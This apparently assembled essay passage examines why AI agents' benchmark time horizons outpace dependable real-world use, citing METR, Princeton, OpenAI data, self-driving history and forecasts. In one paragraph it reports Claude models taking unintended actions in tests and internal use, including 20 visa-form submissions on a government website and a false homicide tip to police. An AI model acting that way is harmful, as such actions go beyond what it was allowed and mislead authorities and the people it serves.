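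Much of what looks like unreliability is therefore a fixed inability to do certain tasks. That could also explain Hamilton's result, since a mixture of easy and hard tasks makes the risk of failure appear to fall with length even if it is constant within each task. A company that learns which two-hour tasks its agent always completes can rely on it for those now, without waiting two years or more for the agent to manage 99% of all two-hour tasks. But six successes in a row are weak evidence that an agent always completes a task, because an agent that fails one run in ten still has a 53% chance of six straight successes.

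Nguyen and Fithian also found that some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were about as difficult for AI as tasks that take them 30, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls within this 2-to-30-minute range, where a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. The measured gap of 2.5 doublings may therefore be due as much to the task set as to anything general about agents.

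### Getting it right every time

The Princeton study of agent reliability discussed earlier measures consistency directly, by comparing repeated runs of the same task. Rabanser and colleagues used twelve measures in all, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The robustness measures test how well an agent copes with changes such as a broken tool or a reworded request. The predictability measures test whether an agent's confidence matches how often it succeeds.

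Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers 15 agents on two benchmarks, concludes that recent gains in ability have brought only small gains in reliability. This seems to conflict with METR's finding that 80% horizons grow about as fast as 50% horizons. Part of the explanation may be that an agent's consistency on a task can fall before it rises. An agent that fails on every run is perfectly consistent, but as it improves, it will often succeed on some runs before it succeeds on all of them. The two groups also used different tasks, and two benchmarks are limited evidence about agents in general.

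Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security* adds that agents behave inconsistently from run to run and cannot tell when they are likely to fail. This policy comment draws on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models from the same research.

A model that could tell when it didn't know an answer would be more dependable without knowing any more. Two models might each know the answers to 80 questions out of 100. If the first answers 12 of the remaining 20 wrongly and declines the rest, 87% of the answers it gives are right. If the second answers only one wrongly and declines 19, 99% of its answers are right, so it is wrong about a tenth as often when it answers. An agent in the middle of a task gains less from declining, because someone else then has to do the work.

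### Tests on real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's own researchers use its coding agents. OpenAI estimated how often the agents completed research tasks without human help, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results.

| Time a person would need | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
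|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depended on the kind of task. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs a finished model for users.

In October the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. But they still scored below 50% on tasks of two to four hours, while METR's tests suggested that the best models could handle tasks a working week long. The horizon on OpenAI's own work was therefore at most a tenth as long as the one METR measured.

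The gap looks wider still at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at the faster pace. That is about twice the lag between 50% and 80% success in METR's own data. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

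Naam's multiples overstate METR's error because he compares the companies' figures with horizons that other people estimated from models' scores on other benchmarks, not with METR's own measurements. METR also timed people who were new to a task, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so four hours of their work might take one of METR's contractors much longer. And if a researcher steps in to save a few minutes, a task the agent would probably have finished may count as not completed "without help". These differences probably explain part of the 33-fold gap, but perhaps not all of it.

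METR's results point to another cause. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and they score substantially lower when a person judges the whole result than when a program runs set tests. The November update included work that depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. However, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

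An outside organisation got a similar result on a wider range of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The best benchmark scores were therefore not enough to meet that standard, though a pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close the models came.

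Benchmarks thus seem to predict whether agents will get better at real work much more reliably than they predict how well agents can do it. A doubling of the METR horizon is a good sign that agents will soon do more of a company's work, but a week-long horizon gives little idea of which jobs they can do unattended. The link may be weaker still outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that across a broad range of economically useful tasks, how long a task takes a person was a poor guide to whether AI would succeed at it.

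OpenAI's researchers use agents that fail on more than half of their two- to four-hour tasks, which makes sense if the researchers can easily check the work. If nobody checks the work and a mistake would do serious harm, an agent may need to succeed 99% of the time. On the type of curve METR uses, agents would reach that level about 33 months after they first complete half of such tasks, even if time horizons keep doubling every four months.

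## What past lags say about when AI will be dependable

Many people who expect a long wait for dependable AI argue from self-driving cars:

1. Self-driving cars impressed experts in demonstrations by 2012 or 2014.
2. Dependable use came much later than those experts expected. Driverless taxis opened to the public in Phoenix 15 years after Stanley's desert race, and most cities still have none.
3. AI agents have now reached the stage the cars had reached then. They do impressive things, but they fail too often to handle important work alone.
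4. AI agents will therefore also need many years to become dependable.

In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) compared the mood of the AI industry to that of the self-driving industry in 2018. That May, Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 minivans for its driverless fleet. Lee was excited because he too believed the technology was about to become a large business.

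Brooks applies the argument to technology in general. He thinks people keep mistaking a research result for a product, and a product for one in wide use. He writes that getting something to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers. If he is right that software takes 20 years or more to spread, a dependable agent released tomorrow would not be in wide use before the mid-2040s.

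In an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karpathy said that in 15 years in AI he had often heard reputable people predict that progress would come sooner than it did, and that he was now "very unimpressed by demos". He expected AI to spread gradually, succeeding at some tasks and failing at others. He also disputed that self-driving had taken a decade, because he thought it was still unfinished.

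Karpathy soon changed his mind about coding agents. In February 2026 he wrote that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reports that he thought the agents had crossed a threshold of coherence. In May he joined Anthropic's team for training new models, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), so he has had a stake in the outcome since then.

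In coding, where agents are already working products, Karpathy's revision undermines the third step of the argument. The Decoder reports that he was losing his ability to write code by hand but could still review it well. His experience is therefore evidence about an agent paired with a skilled reviewer, like a self-driving car with a safety driver. It doesn't show that agents are dependable on their own.

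### How far AI agents resemble the cars

A driverless car has to be very reliable before anyone can use it, but many other AI tasks don't require this. Karpathy accepts this and gives the example of "vibe coding", in which people have an AI write a program without looking closely at the code. A bug does little harm if the program is a personal recipe organiser. Under the break-even formula, an unreliable system can be worth using if its mistakes do little harm or its output is easy to check.

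This reply holds for tasks that people can already hand to AI. It gives no reason to expect a shorter wait for tasks where mistakes are harmful and hard to catch, which Karpathy says include serious commercial software. Patel added that an agent works fast enough to have as many chances to fail in a short time as a person has in a whole career.

Patel then replied that Waymo has to build a whole car for each extra driver, while an AI company can start another copy of its model for very little. Karpathy agreed that software is far easier to change and spread than anything physical. Copying could remove much of the delay Waymo faced in expanding from Phoenix in 2020 to 14 cities in 2026, when it was buying cars and mapping streets. But the six years between Karpathy's perfect ride and the Phoenix service went mostly into removing rare failures, and copying a model also copies its failures.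 A program that succeeds 99.99% of the time and performs 10 million tasks a day will fail 1,000 times a day.

Companies also can't copy the people who check AI's work. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an Ars Technica report on a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because human review became the bottleneck. Karpathy expects social obstacles too, including insurance, legal liability and public interference similar to people putting traffic cones on Waymo's cars.

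The cars also have to react within a fraction of a second. Patel thought this forced their makers to use small models, whereas an office agent can take several minutes and run on a much larger one. Karpathy roughly agreed, though he expected that serving many users at once would limit how long each could wait.

Another difference is that one language model can serve many purposes. Patel suggested that giving a current model a new kind of job would be like taking a finished self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Waymo's expansion partly supports this. It was slow at first, with service in only five major cities in 2025 by Brooks's count, and then sped up. But a new city has much the same traffic lights and pedestrians as the last one, while a model that writes good code may have very little information about how a particular hospital books its operating theatres.

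AI can also help to improve AI, whereas self-driving cars did not help to design their successors. A small METR team examined this effect at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the team estimated the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

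Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

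Even if research has doubled in speed, that would shorten only part of a lag. Suppose a cancer screening program needs four years of engineering and then a two-year wait to find out which cancers it missed. Doubling the speed of the engineering cuts the total from six years to four, and even faster engineering can't bring it below two.

### A 2025 prediction about which abilities would come first

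A 2025 essay from Epoch AI predicted that AI would become superhuman at mathematics well before it could reliably operate ordinary office software. The essay gave a 3 in 5 chance that, by the end of 2027, an AI with 30 days to prove or disprove an arbitrary mathematical statement would succeed more often than any individual mathematician. It predicted that reliable agents for using a computer would arrive "significantly later".

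The prediction was based on how much time and effort it takes to score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Scoring a mathematical proof with a program takes almost none, but someone has to watch an edited video to judge it, and a robot takes minutes for each attempt to load a dishwasher. The web also has a great deal of written mathematics but very little about how a good video editor decides where to cut.

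The mathematical half of the prediction is ahead of schedule. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. These problems weren't a random sample, so they aren't quite the test that Epoch AI described, but mathematicians had tried and failed to solve them.

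There is less direct evidence about computer-using agents, but it fits the prediction. OpenAI's coding agents still failed on more than half of tasks that would take its researchers two to four hours, and no model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. AI Forecast Ledger also describes a report by Anthropic on unintended actions by its Claude models during tests and internal use. The actions included 20 submissions of visa forms on a US government website and a false tip to Philadelphia police about a homicide. The total number of actions Claude took is unknown, so these incidents don't give a failure rate, but they show that an agent at a leading company could still make serious mistakes with an ordinary web form.

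Results on software tasks also support the idea that cheap checking matters. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected it to be only about four times longer.

How easily results can be checked is therefore a better basis for choosing a reference class than whether a technology is "AI" or "software". Reasoning models, which took about 2 years and 8 months to reach a first product, are a useful guide to an agent that writes tested code. Driverless cars are a better guide to an agent that makes payments or operates machinery.

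### Predictions that were too early, and too late

Waymo ordered up to 62,000 minivans, but eight years later its San Francisco licence covered only about a fifteenth as many vehicles, by Brooks's figures. A company that expects to need only a few thousand vehicles doesn't reserve that many, though an order for "up to" a number isn't a firm forecast.

Brooks published dated predictions in January 2018 that were much more cautious. Most give a year before which he thought something would not happen.

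| Brooks's prediction for driverless cars | Not before | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
| Taxi services covering wider areas in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Waymo was in 5 major cities in 2025 and 14 cities by September 2026 |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Not yet |
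| Taxi service with any pick-up and drop-off point, even in a limited area | 2032 | Waymo already comes close |
| A freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | 2021 | Not yet |

His dates for the spread of taxi services have held up well. The Phoenix service opened about three months before the first of those dates, if the city's suburbs count as a major city. He was probably too pessimistic about when riders would be able to choose their own stops, since Waymo already offers something close to that, at least if he allows the service to use remote staff, as he now does for his 50-city prediction.

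A prediction that something won't happen before a certain year can be wrong only if it happens early. Brooks made such a prediction about American freeways having lanes reserved for driverless cars. None has one yet, and his prediction will count as correct however many decades that takes. His record shows that he avoided the industry's over-optimism, but not that he can predict when things will arrive. When he did expect something by a definite date, he was sometimes too optimistic. He now says his prediction that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031 is in grave danger of being wrong.

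Recent forecasts of AI ability have made the opposite mistake. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. The general public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated it most, and AI experts did so by less. Only company leaders tended to be too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

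| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast, higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
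| AI solves a mathematical problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | September 2026, by Todd's account |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment | No large effect by now | No large effect so far |

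The least accurate forecast was the median answer in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, which was off by 28 years. Todd also forecast this badly, giving it only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had assumed there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original insights.

When Cotra made her forecasts for 2026 in January, she wasn't sure whether time horizons had begun to grow faster than their long-run trend. That trend implied that the longest 50% horizon would be somewhat under 20 hours at the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, and gave a one in five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March she thought her forecast was much too low, and by November METR's new tests put the best models at about a working week.

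Forecasts of AI use were much more accurate than forecasts of AI ability. The share of work tasks that used AI was about 1.4 times the forecast, and revenue passed the forecast about five months early. Most forecasters correctly expected little visible effect on the economy. Company insiders may instead have overestimated revenue, since AI Forecast Ledger cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was running $20 billion below its earlier projections.

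None of these figures directly measures dependability. Customers pay for tools that make mistakes, so revenue can grow while failure rates stay high. The 80% time horizon comes closest, and it reached the expected level eight months early. It was 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about seven times as long by the following April. But an 80% success rate is only 0.7 nines, and Todd's comparison includes no forecasts for 99%.

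### A worked forecast for a factory robot

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. When could a factory rely on such a robot without a person watching it?

A sensible target for a robot's success rate depends on how often a factory can tolerate failures. Suppose the robot handles a part every 30 seconds, or 960 in an eight-hour shift. At 96% success, it fails about 38 times a shift, which would keep a worker busy. At 99.9%, it fails about once a shift, so one worker could look after many robots.

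Raising the success rate from 96% to 99.9% means cutting failures from 40 per 1,000 parts to 1, a 40-fold reduction, or 1.6 nines (log₁₀ 40 ≈ 1.6). How long this takes depends on the pace of improvement.

| Assumed pace | Time to go from 96% to 99.9% |
|---|---|
| Failures halve every 4 months | 1.8 years |
| Time horizon doubles every 4 months, under Hamilton's model | 3.0 years |
| Karpathy's estimate for Tesla, 1.7 to 2.5 years per nine | 2.7 to 4.0 years |

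In the fastest case, the robot's failure rate must halve about 5.3 times. This case matches the half-life model for AI agents, in which doubling the time horizon roughly halves the failure rate on a task of fixed length. In Hamilton's model, which fits the agents better, each doubling cuts failures by only about a third, so the robot needs nearly nine doublings.

The four-month pace in both cases comes from software agents, which can make thousands of attempts at once on ordinary computers. Robots must do at least some of their practice with real parts and in real time, so Tesla's pace may be the better guide. However, a factory robot faces far less variety than a car on public roads.

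The starting figure may also be too high. If the robot's success rate fell to 90% on ordinary shifts, with oily parts and badly stacked boxes, it would need to gain two nines instead of 1.6. That would add about five months in the fastest case and eight months to a year at Tesla's pace.

To prove 99.9% reliability at packing, a robot would have to pack about 3,000 parts without a failure, which would take it just over three shifts. A realistic test would need more, to allow for an occasional failure and to cover different parts, but it should take weeks rather than years.

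Proving that the robot rarely hurts anyone takes much longer. To show with 95% confidence that it causes less than one serious injury per million hours, a company would need about 3 million hours without a serious injury. A thousand robots working 16 hours a day would reach that total in about six months, but someone would have to install them first. Their owner could start by fencing them off from people.

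The delays from cost and permission are harder to estimate. A factory robot needs less outside approval than a driverless taxi because the factory's owner controls the building. But the owner has to buy the machines, change the production line around them, and persuade insurers and staff that they are safe. One to three years seems a reasonable allowance for proof, cost and permission together, though no study has measured this delay for robots like these.

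Adding this to the engineering time gives about 3 to 7 years, or late 2029 to late 2033. It could take less time if the company does the safety work while its engineers are still improving the robot, and more if improvement levels off. A factory could use the robot well before then, with a worker nearby to pick up dropped parts, if this cost less than having workers pack the parts themselves.

### What forecasters expected in late 2026

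The best-known forecasts of short timelines come from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, from April 2026, its director Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

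The project first estimated that date from METR's time horizons. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, considered this method weak because nobody knew how long a horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite length would be enough. They also began to use revenue and estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. The speedup estimates partly address the gap between tests and dependable use, because a tool that needs constant correction won't speed up its users much.

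*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The term means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

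METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculated that it implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which had less than a 4% chance of happening so soon even in their most aggressive model. Their methods still give different dates. Extending the trend in AI's skill at choosing research directions gives July to September 2027, while extending the speed-up that employees report gives mid-2028.

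A superhuman AI researcher, as the forecasters define it, would already be in dependable use at one kind of workplace, AI companies, where staff built the models and can test most results by running them. The forecast for all white-collar work is about what AI could do, but a law firm or hospital would still need evidence that the AI is reliable, connections to its own records and often permission before depending on it.

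In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR's report concerns only AI research. AI that is superhuman at it might still lack data from other fields, where experience is harder to collect. He also suspects that Anthropic's progress sped up partly because it had more computing power for experiments. If so, AI accounts for less of the acceleration, and further gains may require more chips.

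The size of the gap between tests and real work is also in dispute. Naam calculates that the 80% time horizons implied by *AI 2027* are more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google have seen in their own work. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in that scenario. The two figures could differ this much because Todd's covers overall progress and Naam's covers a particular measure of reliable work. But Redwood Research estimates only a two- to threefold gap, at 50% success, between METR's tasks and randomly chosen work at AI companies, and doubts that the gap is growing quickly.

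Redwood Research's two figures together imply that the 50% horizon is 40 to 60 times as long on easily checked software tasks as on ordinary work at an AI company. That would help explain why people looking at the same models have such different expectations. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026), the podcaster Rob Wiblin lists this gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting advanced AI. He describes attempts to measure it by having AI run simulated vending machines, live events and a real café.

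Some people expect sufficiently capable AI to remove the later delays as well. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes the view that superintelligence would transform the world very soon after it arrived, even though electricity and the internet took decades. Such a system could fix its own rare failures and help each customer install it, so its makers would not have to do this work case by case. However, it would still have to wait for slow results, such as those of a medical trial, unless people decided to trust it without them.

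Mowshowitz warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that people discussing when AI will arrive often mean different dates. He distinguishes when a system gains an ability from when it affects the physical world. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a similar split between Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that, before 2029, AI will improve itself until it is more competent than any human expert. Erdil gives about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. He expects AI in 2027 to control robots that fold laundry and do other simple physical tasks at roughly human speed. He gives no success rate, so this prediction could come true even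 if the robots still fail often enough to need a person nearby.
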